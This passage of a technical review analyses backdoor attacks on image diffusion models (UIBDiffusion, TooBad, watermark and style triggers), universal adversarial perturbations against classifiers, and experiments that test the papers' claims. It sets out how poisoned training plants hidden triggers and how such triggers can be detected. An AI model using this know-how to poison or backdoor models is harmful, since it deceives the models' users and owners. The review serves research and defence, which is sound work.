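| One fixed pattern | CelebA-HQ | 12.39 | 11.19 | 0.0046 |
| Two fixed patterns, two targets | CIFAR-10 | 12.80 | 13.77 | 0.0044 and 0.000002 |
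| Pattern drawn afresh each time | CIFAR-10 | 12.80 | 12.86 | 0.00002 |

The experiments measure MSE and not ASR, which leaves some doubt about how consistently the trigger works. In the first row, where the target was the hat, the average MSE could mean that about 1.3% of the generations missed the target entirely or that all of them were slightly off.

With a higher poison rate, the model reproduced the hat more accurately, but its ordinary images got worse. At 50%, the MSE fell to 0.000002 and the FID rose to 18.31. Li and colleagues call that FID comparable to the clean model's 12.80, which seems generous. When they fine-tuned a finished model at the same poison rate instead of training from scratch, the FID was between 6.2 and 8.6, so how the attacker trains the model matters as much as the poison rate.

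The last row of the table is a borderline case. Li and colleagues call this trigger sample-specific because they draw a new pattern δ′ for each generation from a Gaussian with mean δ and variance 1. But δ′ does not depend on the noise they add it to, and is just the fixed pattern δ plus more random noise. Averaging several hundred triggered arrays would reveal δ, as it would with a fixed trigger.

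The extra noise also makes the trigger easier to detect. The variances of δ′ and ε add to 2, while ordinary starting noise has a variance of 1. Unless the software rescales the sum, a single CIFAR-10 array is enough to reveal the difference. The doubled variance may explain the very low MSE, since it gives the network a second sign that the trigger is present.

### When the input is a photograph

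In inpainting and editing, the model receives a photograph as well as the starting noise. An attacker can hide the trigger in the photograph and leave the noise unchanged. People look at photographs but hardly ever at starting noise, so it matters more here that the trigger is faint.

Li and colleagues attack a model that fills in a blanked-out region of a photograph by following a text instruction. A small neural network takes the photograph, the shape of the blank region and the target image, and computes a faint pattern for the rest of the photograph. The blank region has to stay at exactly zero, because any other value there would reveal the trigger. Each photograph gets its own pattern, so the trigger is sample-specific.

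On MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, the triggered model produced the hat with an MSE of 0.0069, whatever the text asked for. The trigger's size limit was 0.04, a fifth of the limit in the main noise experiments. Without the trigger, the model worked almost exactly as before, with an FID of 1.01 compared with 1.00. Li and colleagues did not test a fixed pattern in this setting, so their results do not show whether the trigger had to be adapted to each photograph.

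The poisoned loss is also simpler because the starting noise is ordinary, so the network only has to predict ε, with no added trigger term. The difference between SDE and ODE samplers that made BadDiffusion fail should therefore not arise.

Li and colleagues suggest that a company could plant such a backdoor in its own model to prove ownership later. In their test, triggered photographs gave an average MSE of 0.026 in the marked model and 0.452 in an unmarked one. The scheme works only if the trigger has no effect on models that were not trained with it, so a trigger that was model-agnostic in the classifier sense would be useless.

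### Watermarks and styles

An invisible watermark is a message that software hides in an image by slightly changing its pixels. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, use one as a trigger for InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits photographs according to written instructions. They hide the same 100-bit message in every poisoned photograph, but the watermarking network changes different pixels in different photographs, so the trigger is sample-specific by the definition used here, which concerns the pattern. The attacker can still mark any photograph with the same message and software, which is nearly as convenient as using a fixed pattern.

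The attack success rate depended on the watermarking network. It was 95.6% with StegaStamp, 89.4% with RoSteALS and 55.2% with VINE. VINE changed the photographs least, but with VINE 11.4% of unmarked photographs also produced the target. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to how much each watermark changes the compressed version of the photograph that the diffusion model uses. StegaStamp changed it most. The explanation is plausible because a diffusion model cannot respond to a change that the compression removes, but three watermarking networks are little evidence for a general rule.

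A trigger in a photograph also has to keep working after ordinary image processing. The StegaStamp trigger still worked 85.1% of the time after JPEG compression, but only 1.9% of the time after rotation.

In Gungnir, Zhang and colleagues use an artistic style as the trigger, such as that of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, instead of a fixed pattern or message. Pictures of a beach and a crowd in this style should both activate the backdoor, even if they share no pixel values. The starting noise is again ordinary. The trigger is universal in a loose sense because it works across many subjects, but nobody could subtract it from one picture and add it to another. The ASR was 61.5%, well below what fixed triggers usually achieve. Requesting the style in the text prompt also activated the backdoor, so a user could activate it by accident, which is very unlikely with a secret pattern.

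### Which invisible trigger came first

In December 2024, Han and colleagues described UIBDiffusion as, to the best of their knowledge, the first imperceptible backdoor attack on diffusion models. Li and colleagues had published their faint, fixed trigger for starting noise six months earlier. The UIBDiffusion paper does not cite this work, so Han and colleagues may not have known of it.

The claim could still hold if Li and colleagues' triggers were perceptible. Li and colleagues call them nearly indistinguishable from the original input, but Chen and colleagues say people can still see them. Neither group tested this on human viewers. Li and colleagues' limit of 0.04 for photographs equals the largest change Han and colleagues report for their own CIFAR-10 trigger. If both groups use the same pixel scale, it is hard to call one trigger imperceptible and the other not.

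Li and colleagues also claim to be the first to use invisible image triggers against diffusion models, but Sui and colleagues published their learned trigger four months earlier, in February 2024. That trigger was designed to escape a statistical detector, so whether it counts as invisible depends on whether the observer is a program or a person. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting had already hidden triggers in text prompts in 2022 by replacing letters with non-Latin characters that look the same, although they altered the text encoder and not the diffusion model.

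TooBad has a similar problem. In June 2026, Truong and Le claimed to be the first to optimise triggers directly within the diffusion process, but the inner optimisation used by Li and colleagues already ran through the sampler. Truong and Le discuss UIBDiffusion as earlier work on learned triggers but don't discuss Li and colleagues. TooBad's newer step is to optimise the trigger on an untampered model, before poisoning begins.

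UIBDiffusion has a better claim to novelty in the source of its trigger pattern. Han and colleagues derived it from an attack on image classifiers, whereas Li and colleagues optimised theirs through the diffusion model they were attacking.

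## From universal perturbations against classifiers to triggers

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and decision boundaries separate the regions. An adversarial perturbation is a small array d that moves a particular image x across a boundary, so that

C(x + d) ≠ C(x)

where C(x) is the label that the classifier gives x. The smallest such perturbation is the shortest path from the image to a boundary.

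When the boundary is flat, one can find this path by hand. Suppose an image has two pixels, and its label depends on whether a score is positive or negative. The score is 3 times the first pixel plus 4 times the second plus a constant, and it equals 5 for this image. Lowering the first pixel by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 reduces the score by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so a move of length 1 puts the image on the boundary. Reaching the boundary by changing only the first pixel would take a move of length 1.67.

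A neural network's decision boundaries are curved, but DeepFool, a common method, treats the nearby ones as flat. It takes the shortest step to one of them and repeats this from the new point until the label changes. The resulting perturbation is meant for one image, so the attacker has to run the calculation again for each new image.

### One pattern for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single pattern can change the labels of most photographs. They call a pattern v universal if it meets two conditions:

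‖v‖_p ≤ ξ

P(C(x + v) ≠ C(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the pattern's size to at most ξ, measured as its Euclidean length (p = 2) or its largest change to any pixel (p = ∞). The second condition requires the pattern to change the classifier's label for at least a fraction 1−δ of all images. The fraction it actually changes is the fooling rate. The fooling rate compares the classifier's labels with and without the pattern, so an image whose label changes from wrong to right also counts.

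The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current v already changes the label of photograph x_i, the algorithm moves on to the next one. Otherwise, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation Δv_i that moves x_i + v across a decision boundary, and adds Δv_i to v.

The sum may now exceed the budget, so the algorithm projects it back, replacing it with the nearest pattern that fits. If the budget limits how much any pixel can change, the algorithm clips each change that exceeds the limit. For example, if v changes a pixel by 8 and the new perturbation adds 5, a budget of 10 reduces the total from 13 to 10. If the budget limits the pattern's Euclidean length, the algorithm scales the whole pattern down until it fits.

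Clipping the pattern, or later pushing it in another direction, can undo its effect on earlier photographs, so the algorithm makes several passes through the set and stops when the fooling rate reaches the goal. It searches for a universal pattern within the size limit, not necessarily the smallest one. Many such patterns exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced five for the same network by shuffling the photographs, and any two were nearly perpendicular.

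The researchers computed a pattern for each of six networks, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives each pattern's fooling rates on 50,000 other photographs, for the network used to compute it and for the other five.

| Network used to compute the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
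|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The patterns did almost as well on new photographs as on those used to compute them. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per category, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones.

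Transfer to other networks was weaker but still substantial, and it was strongest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. An attacker can therefore compute a pattern on a public network and use it against one they have never seen, although it will probably fail on about half the photographs.

### Why such patterns exist

A random pattern is a poor way to reach a decision boundary because only about 1/√n of its length points in any given direction, where n is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that fraction is about 1/55. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random pattern would need a length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet photograph. Their universal pattern, with a length of 2,000, fooled CaffeNet 85% of the time, compared with 10% for random patterns of the same length.

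If the boundaries near different photographs were oriented in unrelated directions, the best universal pattern would be about as long as a random one. The researchers concluded that the boundaries must be aligned. To test this, they computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many photographs. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so its direction shows the boundary's orientation. Most of the directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images.

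They then drew a random pattern of length 2,000 from the 100 main dimensions of this subspace, and it fooled the network on nearly 38% of new photographs. The alignment explains a good part of the effect. The algorithm does better because it searches for the best direction instead of drawing one at random. However, this analysis covers only CaffeNet. For a pattern to transfer between networks, they would also have to share some of these directions, which the experiment did not measure.

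With the universal pattern added, GoogLeNet assigned most photographs to a few dominant labels, although nothing in the algorithm that computes the pattern favours any label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesise that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting images, but they did not measure the regions. Later papers listed in *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) study the patterns' spatial frequencies and how images and perturbations influence each other.

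This weakness is hard to remove by retraining. The researchers continued training VGG-F on photographs that carried universal patterns, then computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. It rose to 80.0% after a second round, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. The network apparently learned to resist some patterns but remained vulnerable to others.

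### Adding a distortion

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, replaced the sum of pushes with a neural network that produces the pattern. Their method, GUAP, also distorts the photograph slightly before adding the pattern:

x_adv = F(x) + v

The distortion F is a flow field, which gives each pixel a small displacement. The pixel takes its new value from the displaced position, usually by blending the pixels around that position. If a pixel of value 0.8 takes a tenth of its new value from a neighbour of value 0.2, it becomes 0.9·0.8 + 0.1·0.2 = 0.74. The displacements are the same for every photograph, so the distortion is universal, like the pattern. People hardly notice it in most pictures, but it can visibly bend straight lines.

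One generator network produces both parts from an array of random numbers. The method scales each part to its own budget, applies both to a batch of photographs, and feeds the results to a fixed classifier. It then adjusts the generator to increase the classifier's loss, which measures how far the predictions for the altered photographs are from those for the originals.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit, so the generator could raise the average by driving the loss very high on a few photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore use log(loss + 1) for each photograph. Without the logarithm, raising the loss on one photograph from 1 to 100 adds 99 to the total, while raising it on ten photographs from 1 to 3 adds only 20. With the logarithm, the gains are 3.9 and 6.9, so the generator does better by fooling the classifier on the ten photographs.

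The table compares the original algorithm with GUAP on VGG-19 classifiers. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.04 is about 10 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Method | Largest pixel change | Distortion | Fooling rate, CIFAR-10 | Fooling rate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 0.04 | no | 57.2% | 77.8% |
| GUAP | 0.04 | no | 84.3% | 94.8% |
| GUAP | 0.03 | yes | 86.9% | 97.0% |
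| GUAP | 0.04 | yes | 89.6% | 99.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the generator and its loss, since GUAP without distortion already beats the original algorithm by 17 to 27 percentage points. The distortion adds a few more points and lets the attacker use a fainter pattern.

Attacks transfer unevenly between networks. With a pixel limit of 0.03 and the distortion, an attack made on VGG-16 fooled the other three ImageNet networks at least 90% of the time. An attack made on GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 only 41.6% of the time and VGG-19 31.7%. Zhang and colleagues write that GoogLeNet's attack fooled all the other networks more than 82% of the time, but that matches the results for the other networks' attacks on GoogLeNet. They probably read down a column of their table instead of along a row.

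### How UIBDiffusion makes its trigger

Han and colleagues chose GUAP as their model because patterns from the original algorithm gave a lower ASR when they tried them as triggers. Their generator also starts from random numbers and produces a distortion f and an additive pattern τ. A pretrained classifier, either a VGG or a ResNet, labels each training photograph before and after the change. Training adjusts the generator to increase

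H(C(x ⊗ f + τ), C(x))

Here H is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, and x ⊗ f is the distorted photograph. Training updates only the generator, using the fixed classifier's output to measure how well the current pattern works. After each update, the method scales τ so that its largest value equals the budget.

After training, Han and colleagues keep τ as the trigger and drop the distortion. A distortion would make a poor trigger because the backdoored model receives noise with a mean of zero. Moving and blending the noise values leaves their mean at zero, but the poisoned process described earlier depends on a shift in the mean. Adding a pattern to the noise produces that shift.

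Dropping the distortion weakens the link to GUAP's results. The classifier's output during training depends on both τ and f, so τ may work less well without f. GUAP reports fooling rates for the additive pattern trained alone and for both parts used together, but not for a pattern trained with a distortion and then used without one.

Nothing in the generator's loss refers to a diffusion model or to starting noise, whereas TooBad needs a diffusion model to compute its trigger.

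### The same pattern in two roles

The array τ can serve as a universal perturbation or as a trigger, but the two attacks have little else in common.

| | Universal perturbation | UAP-based trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | A classifier that the attacker has not modified | A diffusion model that the attacker has trained |
| When the attacker acts | After training | During training, and again when adding the trigger at generation |
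| Input | A photograph | Starting noise |
| Success | The label changes to any other label | The output matches one target image |
| Why it works | The classifier already has a flaw | The model has learned to respond to the pattern |

The last row explains why universal perturbations transfer between classifiers, which have similar flaws, while a trigger works only in a poisoned model.

A universal perturbation has to be strong enough to push images across the decision boundaries of a fixed classifier, and shrinking it lowers the fooling rate. A backdoor attacker can also compensate for a faint trigger by changing the model, for example by using more poisoned examples or training for longer. In principle, a trigger could therefore be too weak to fool any classifier and still work, as long as the diffusion model can learn to detect it in the noise.

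Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, turn the distinction into a test. A pattern η is a genuine trigger for a label y only if a clean model rarely responds to it:

P(C_clean(x + η) = y) ≤ δ′, where δ′ is small

If a clean classifier already gives the attacker's label to most images with the pattern, a high attack success rate (ASR) after poisoning is little evidence of a backdoor. UIBDiffusion avoids this problem in diffusion models, because its trigger has an ASR of 0% on untampered ones.

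### Universal perturbations as triggers in classifiers

Researchers had used universal perturbations as triggers in poisoned classifiers years before UIBDiffusion. In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018), Liao, Zhong and colleagues changed the original universal perturbation algorithm to push images of one class towards a label chosen by the attacker. In their traffic-sign experiments, for example, the pattern pushes "no entry" signs towards "ahead only". The pattern covers only one class of images, so it is less universal than the original perturbations.

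The pattern also doesn't have to change the labels a clean classifier gives. It only has to bring the images close to the decision boundary, because the attacker then adds some of them to the training set with the wrong label, and the classifier learns to give that label to images with the pattern. Liao and colleagues compared this pattern with a simple one that brightens one pixel in every block of four. Both could change a pixel by at most 10 out of 255. The table gives the average ASR over five pairs of signs when the attacker poisoned the data before training.

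| Poisoned examples | Attacker has the training data | ASR, universal-style pattern | ASR, simple pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | yes | 97.6% | 88.2% |
| 10,000 | no | 91.6% | 50.9% |
| 4,000 | yes | 94.8% | 72.1% |
| 4,000 | no | 88.1% | 22.0% |

The universal-style pattern had the largest advantage when the attacker had the fewest resources. Liao and colleagues say this is because the classifier already implicitly recognises such a pattern, so it can learn it from fewer and less varied examples. On CIFAR-10 the advantage disappeared, and both patterns scored above 98%.

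The comparison is not entirely fair to the simple pattern, which changes only a quarter of the pixels. Its changes therefore have a root mean square of 5, while those of the universal-style pattern can reach 10. When Liao and colleagues reduced the universal-style pattern's limit to 6, which also caps its root mean square at 6, the two patterns did about equally well in a test that poisoned the data during a model update. Much of the universal-style pattern's advantage may therefore come from its larger total change rather than its direction.

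A test with blurred images gives some support to the idea that direction matters. Blurring reduced the universal-style pattern's ASR by 34.6% and left the simple pattern's almost unchanged. Liao and colleagues think the blurred pattern no longer pushes images across the boundary.

Xia and colleagues argued more generally in 2023 that classifiers already have flaws, and that strengthening one should be easier than planting a new one. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) repeats this argument. An attacker normally needs a network trained on the victim's full dataset to find the flaws, but the paper instead computes the pattern with CLIP, a public network trained to match images with descriptions.

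Wang and Zhao test this argument more rigorously by measuring triggers on clean classifiers as well as poisoned ones. They study knowledge distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Their attacker poisons only the teacher and hopes the student will learn the backdoor from it.

In a reimplementation of ADBA, an earlier attack of this type, the trigger made a clean CIFAR-10 teacher choose the attacker's label for 94.4% of images from other classes. Poisoning the teacher raised this rate only to 97.6%, so most of the apparent success did not depend on the backdoor. Poisoning also lowered the teacher's accuracy on ordinary images from 90.6% to 73.8%.

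Wang and Zhao then made a deliberately weak trigger. Their method pushes images towards the attacker's label only while the pattern succeeds on fewer than 5% of them, and it penalises other changes of label. This trigger worked on 4.9% of images with a clean teacher and on 99.97% with a poisoned one. A plain white square of 5×5 pixels had almost no effect on the clean teacher but reached 98.5% after poisoning. A classifier can evidently learn a trigger very well without having any prior weakness to it.

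A model's existing weakness to a trigger may still help the attack when the model learns the backdoor less directly. On a set of 50 ImageNet categories, Wang and Zhao relaxed the limits so that the trigger raised the share of a clean teacher's predictions that matched the attacker's label by 21 percentage points instead of 7. In one form of distillation, this increased the ASR on the student from 42.8% to 88.8%. The poisoned teachers' ASR was almost 100% in both cases, so the stronger trigger made a difference only for the student, which had never seen a poisoned example.

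Planting a trigger can also make a classifier more vulnerable to universal perturbations. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, found that universal perturbations against backdoored classifiers need smaller changes than those against clean ones. They attribute this to a shortcut that the backdoor creates from every class to the attacker's label. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports that people without the original trigger can build substitutes from adversarial examples, so the attacker is not the only one who can exploit the backdoor.

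A classifier's response to a planted trigger can still be stronger than its response to a universal perturbation. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes a defence that computes a universal perturbation from 300 clean images and adds it to each suspect image. The perturbation changes the labels the classifier gives to clean images, while images that carry the trigger keep the attacker's label.

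The classifier results give only weak support for using universal perturbations as triggers in diffusion models. Liao and colleagues' pattern starts with an advantage because it pushes images towards the attacker's label in a network much like the victim's. The UIBDiffusion pattern comes from a network with a different task and pushes photographs towards no particular label. Even if an untampered diffusion model responded to the pattern, there is no reason to expect the response to bring its output closer to a picture of a cat.

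## Whether fooling a classifier makes a trigger work

Han and colleagues wanted a trigger that works on any input, succeeds reliably and escapes notice. They turned to universal perturbations because these seemed to have the right properties already. Their reasoning comes down to three steps:

1. A universal perturbation affects most images, carries over from one model to another, and is hard to see.
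2. A good trigger needs the same properties.
3. Universal perturbations therefore make good triggers.

The experiments in the previous section support the first step, but only for classifiers. A diffusion model doesn't classify anything, so the conclusion follows only if the properties mean the same thing for both kinds of network.

### Which properties carry over

Changing a classifier's decision on most images has no direct counterpart in a diffusion model. A trigger, whether a grey box or a universal perturbation, works on any starting noise because training has taught the model to produce one particular picture when the trigger is present.

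Transfer between classifiers doesn't help either, since a trigger works only in models where someone has planted it.

A universal perturbation stays faint when it is used as a trigger in a diffusion model, but faint patterns are easy to make. Universal perturbations are unusual because they fool classifiers despite being faint, and this helps a trigger only if diffusion models have a similar weakness.

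A trigger that fools a classifier might also work in a diffusion model, because networks trained on photographs tend to learn similar filters for edges and textures. A pattern that strongly activates these filters in a classifier could also activate them in a diffusion model, which would then need less training to recognise it. This is probably the best argument for UIBDiffusion, and it resembles Liao and colleagues' explanation of their traffic-sign results.

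An untampered DDPM produced black images from triggered noise, which may support this idea because it suggests that the pattern disturbs a model even without poisoning. But the untampered NCSN still produced ordinary images, and a random pattern of the same size might also have turned the DDPM's images black.

### The argument from distribution shift

Han and colleagues also argue that a backdoor needs an evident shift in the distribution of the starting noise, and that this shift must last through denoising. They say their trigger causes a shift similar to that of earlier, visible triggers, and they illustrate this with a diagram. One can also calculate the shift at the start.

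Adding a trigger τ to the starting noise moves its mean from 0 to τ and leaves its variance at 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is then

½·‖τ‖²

where ‖τ‖ is the trigger's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Shuffling the trigger's pixels would not change this number. It would probably destroy most of the trigger's ability to fool a classifier, which depends on how the values are arranged. The size of the shift therefore gives no reason to prefer a universal perturbation to any other pattern of the same length.

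Both kinds of trigger move the mean of the noise, but the shifts are also less similar than the diagram suggests. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues found that their trigger changes a photograph by a length of 1.80, compared with 6.21 for earlier triggers. If the same lengths apply to the starting noise, the divergences are 1.6 and 19.3, a twelvefold difference.

### The comparison with the original algorithm

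Han and colleagues varied how they made the trigger in two experiments. In the first, they compared their adapted trigger with a pattern from the original universal perturbation algorithm. In the second, they used two classifiers, a VGG and a ResNet, to guide the adapted method. The poison rate was 5% in the second experiment, but the paper doesn't give the rate for the first.

| Experiment | Trigger | ASR | MSE | SSIM | FID |
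|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Original algorithm | 43.75% | 0.0922 | 0.619 | 20.88 |
| First | Adapted method | 100% | 0.0005 | 0.997 | 19.77 |
| Second | Adapted method, VGG | 100% | 0.0017 | 0.990 | 19.57 |
| Second | Adapted method, ResNet | 100% | 0.0023 | 0.989 | 18.96 |

The first experiment shows that a universal perturbation isn't necessarily a good trigger. Han and colleagues say the adapted trigger worked better because it shifts the noise distribution clearly, while the original pattern shifts it only slightly. But the shift depends only on length, so this explanation amounts to saying that the adapted trigger was longer. They don't report the original pattern's length.

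A difference in length could well be the cause. In another test, the same researchers made their own trigger stronger and found that the attack succeeded more often and after less training. If the original pattern was shorter, the first experiment may have measured the effect of size rather than any link to classifiers.

If the two patterns had the same length, the researchers' explanation fails and the direction of the pattern must matter. The fooling rate would then be a plausible explanation, since the method that UIBDiffusion adapts fools classifiers more often than the original algorithm. If it is the right one, patterns that fool classifiers more often should also make better triggers, as the argument for UIBDiffusion implies. Repeating the experiment with the original pattern scaled to the length of the adapted one would help separate the two explanations.

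The 43.75% may also be imprecise. It is exactly 7 out of 16, so it could come from as few as 16 images. In that case, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

The other measures suggest a rate near the top of that range. Suppose the target was the hat and each generation either reproduced it or missed it completely. A complete miss has an MSE of about 0.241 and an SSIM close to 0, so the average MSE of 0.0922 and the average SSIM of 0.619 both imply that about 62% of the generations succeeded. The adapted trigger still did much better, but the gap may be closer to 40 percentage points than to 56.

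### What the choice of classifier shows

The second experiment shows that the attack does not depend on the peculiarities of one classifier, so an attacker can use either network.

The experiment doesn't show that the attacker needs a classifier, because it didn't test a trigger made without one. Both triggers came from the same method and were optimised to fool a network trained on photographs. The paper also doesn't report how often each trigger fooled classifiers, so we can't tell whether the one that fooled them more often was easier to plant.

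Both triggers also reached the maximum ASR, so the model may have learned one much more easily than the other without the scores differing. Comparing them at a lower poison rate, where some generations fail, would be more informative. It would also be useful to test a trigger made with an untrained classifier, whose weights are still random. If that trigger worked equally well, the attack's success could not be due to flaws that a classifier learns from photographs.

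Han and colleagues prefer the ResNet trigger because its model had a slightly lower FID (by 0.6), but they don't report how much the FID varies between repeated runs with the same trigger.

### The missing random pattern

A more basic test would be to use a random pattern of the same size as the trigger. Han and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear from their results how much of the benefit comes from fooling a classifier and how much from having any fixed pattern.

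In theory, a random pattern should do just as well. The best way to detect a known pattern in Gaussian noise is to multiply each value in the array by the pattern's value at that pixel and add up the results. Without the trigger, the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ‖τ‖. Adding the trigger raises the mean to ‖τ‖², which is ‖τ‖ standard deviations higher, whatever the pattern looks like.

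Unlike an ideal detector, a real network may pick up some patterns more easily than others for reasons unrelated to whether they fool classifiers. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole array, so it may learn a repeated texture more easily than a pattern with no repetition. The poisoned training examples also contain photographs, which vary more in their broad areas of colour than in fine detail, so a fine pattern may stand out better against them than a smooth one of the same length.

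Experiments by Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, support the view that a diffusion model can learn a pattern in its noise without any prior weakness to it. They replaced the training noise with number sequences from simple formulas, such as x_{n+1} = a·x_n·(1−x_n). They adjusted the values so that each still followed a normal distribution and only the order differed from ordinary noise.

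One test also replaced the training images with random arrays, so that the model had no images to learn from. The lowest average loss that any model could reach with truly random noise was then 0.184. Models trained on the patterned sequences had a loss below this limit when tested on the same kind of sequence, and above it on ordinary noise. Models trained on ordinary noise stayed close to 0.184 even when the test noise was patterned, so the ability to use the patterns must have come from training.

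Deng and colleagues likewise interpret the trigger in TrojDiff as a cue that training repeatedly pairs with the target. This interpretation does not involve classifiers, but it does not rule out that a universal perturbation is easier to learn than other cues. The experiments used only small models trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

When Deng and colleagues shuffled the values of a patterned sequence, the model lost most of its advantage, even though the set of values was unchanged. A similar control for UIBDiffusion would shuffle its trigger once and use the result in every poisoned example. The shuffled trigger would have the same length and largest value as the original, but a different arrangement. Unlike the shuffled sequences, it would still be a fixed pattern that the model could learn, so the test would show whether the original arrangement makes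 learning easier.

If several shuffled triggers worked as well as the original at low poison rates, fooling a classifier would contribute nothing, and UIBDiffusion would be just a faint fixed pattern planted with the VillanDiffusion loss. If the shuffled triggers did worse, the original's arrangement would matter, but perhaps only because of its texture. The next step would be to test a pattern that has a similar texture but rarely fools classifiers.

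### TooBad steers the diffusion model instead

Truong and Le argue that a trigger guided by a classifier mainly makes the attack harder to notice and does little to make it more efficient. In TooBad, they optimise the trigger on a diffusion model instead. They started from the observation that, with the same training procedure, the model learned to respond to some visible triggers faster than to others.

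Their explanation starts with an untampered model. Given noise with a trigger in it, such a model usually produces a strange image, far from both its training data and the attacker's target. By chance, some triggers lead to images a little closer to the target. Truong and Le therefore search for a trigger that brings the images as close as possible before any poisoning. The search minimises

L(δ) = E‖√ᾱ_t·y + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖²

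Here δ is the trigger, y is the target image and ε is the starting noise. M(ε + δ, t) is the partly denoised array that the untampered model reaches at step t when it starts from triggered noise. The first two terms give the target image noised to the level of step t. The average is over many starting noises and steps, and the model's weights stay fixed.

At t = 0, the loss compares the finished image with the target. At the first denoising step, where t is close to T, the target is almost absent and the model has hardly changed its input, so the two arrays differ by little more than δ. That part of the loss is lower when the trigger is small. To keep the trigger hidden, Truong and Le also limit its largest value and the number of pixel values it changes.

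If a model could generate only the target y, an ODE sampler would take the starting noise ε along exactly the path √ᾱ_t·y + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε. For ODE samplers, the loss at the intermediate steps therefore measures how far the triggered but untampered model is from behaving like one that can generate only y. An SDE sampler keeps replacing the original noise with fresh noise, so some of the loss would remain even with a perfect trigger.

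Poisoning has to change the model's weights until triggered noise leads to the target. If the trigger already moves the model's output toward the target, smaller changes should be enough. That would require fewer poisoned examples and less training, and Truong and Le report both. The search took about five minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly two hours to plant the backdoor.

This approach has the advantage of using the type of network the attacker wants to change, so the attacker doesn't have to assume that a classifier and a diffusion model share the same weaknesses. Li and colleagues also planted faint triggers without a classifier, which shows that an attacker doesn't need one, although they kept adjusting the pattern while they trained the model. Their ablations vary the trigger's size and the poison rate, but not how they choose the pattern.

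### Whether the steering explains the result

An image closer to the target does not always leave the model with less to learn. The loss is based on differences in pixel values, so an image can be close to the target hat by this measure without containing any part of a hat. Since the target has large dark areas, a trigger that only darkened the images would also reduce the loss. The paper's main text doesn't report how close the untampered model's images came to the target, which would be the most direct check on the explanation.

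TooBad's trigger may also be larger than UIBDiffusion's. Truong and Le allow a fifth of the values to change by up to 0.15, so on CIFAR-10 the trigger's length can reach 0.15·√614, or about 3.7. That is roughly twice the 1.80 that Han and colleagues report for UIBDiffusion's trigger. If the two papers use the same pixel scale, an ideal detector would find a TooBad trigger of that length much more easily than UIBDiffusion's, whatever its direction. Some of TooBad's advantage over UIBDiffusion could therefore come from the size of its trigger.

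UIBDiffusion and TooBad may also construct their poisoned examples differently. UIBDiffusion adds its trigger to a photograph, which is absent at generation. The equation for TooBad's poisoned process contains only δ, so the noisiest training examples would match the noise from which generation starts. However, the paper's text describes blending the trigger into the whole poisoned image, which suggests that a photograph is present. If the equation is right, TooBad's model has an easier task for reasons unrelated to how Truong and Le chose the trigger.

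The ablations in the paper's main text remove the limit on the trigger's values or on the number of values it changes, and measure how well defences then detect the attack. None of them replaces the optimised trigger with a random one of the same size. The attack also succeeded with a cat and a stop sign as targets, but this doesn't test the explanation, because the method makes a new trigger for each target.

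A better test would be to plant the cat using the trigger optimised for the hat. If this were as easy as planting the cat with its own trigger, steering the model towards the target could not explain TooBad's efficiency. If it were much harder, that explanation would have good support.

### The cost of tying a trigger to one target

TooBad's triggers are not universal over targets, so each new target needs its own search. Most attackers would lose little by this, because a model with one trigger and one target produces only one hidden picture. Even for ten models with ten different targets, the searches would take under an hour at five minutes each, compared with about twenty hours to plant the backdoors.

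The need for a suitable diffusion model may be a greater restriction, but only if the attacker wants to prepare the trigger in advance, because an attacker who fine-tunes the victim model already has one. UIBDiffusion needs a classifier and some photographs, and the attacker can make the trigger before choosing the model or the target.

Reusing a pattern is also risky for the attacker. Han and colleagues said they would release their triggers, and once a pattern is public, anyone can add it to a suspect model's starting noise and see whether the same picture keeps appearing. An attacker can avoid this by using a new trigger for every attack.

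It is still unclear whether either method of choosing a trigger is better than drawing one at random. An experiment could do much to answer this by comparing a UIBDiffusion trigger, a shuffled copy of it, a TooBad trigger made for the right target and one made for the wrong target. All four triggers would need to have the same length and be used in the same form of poisoned example, with a poison rate low enough for some of the attacks to fail.

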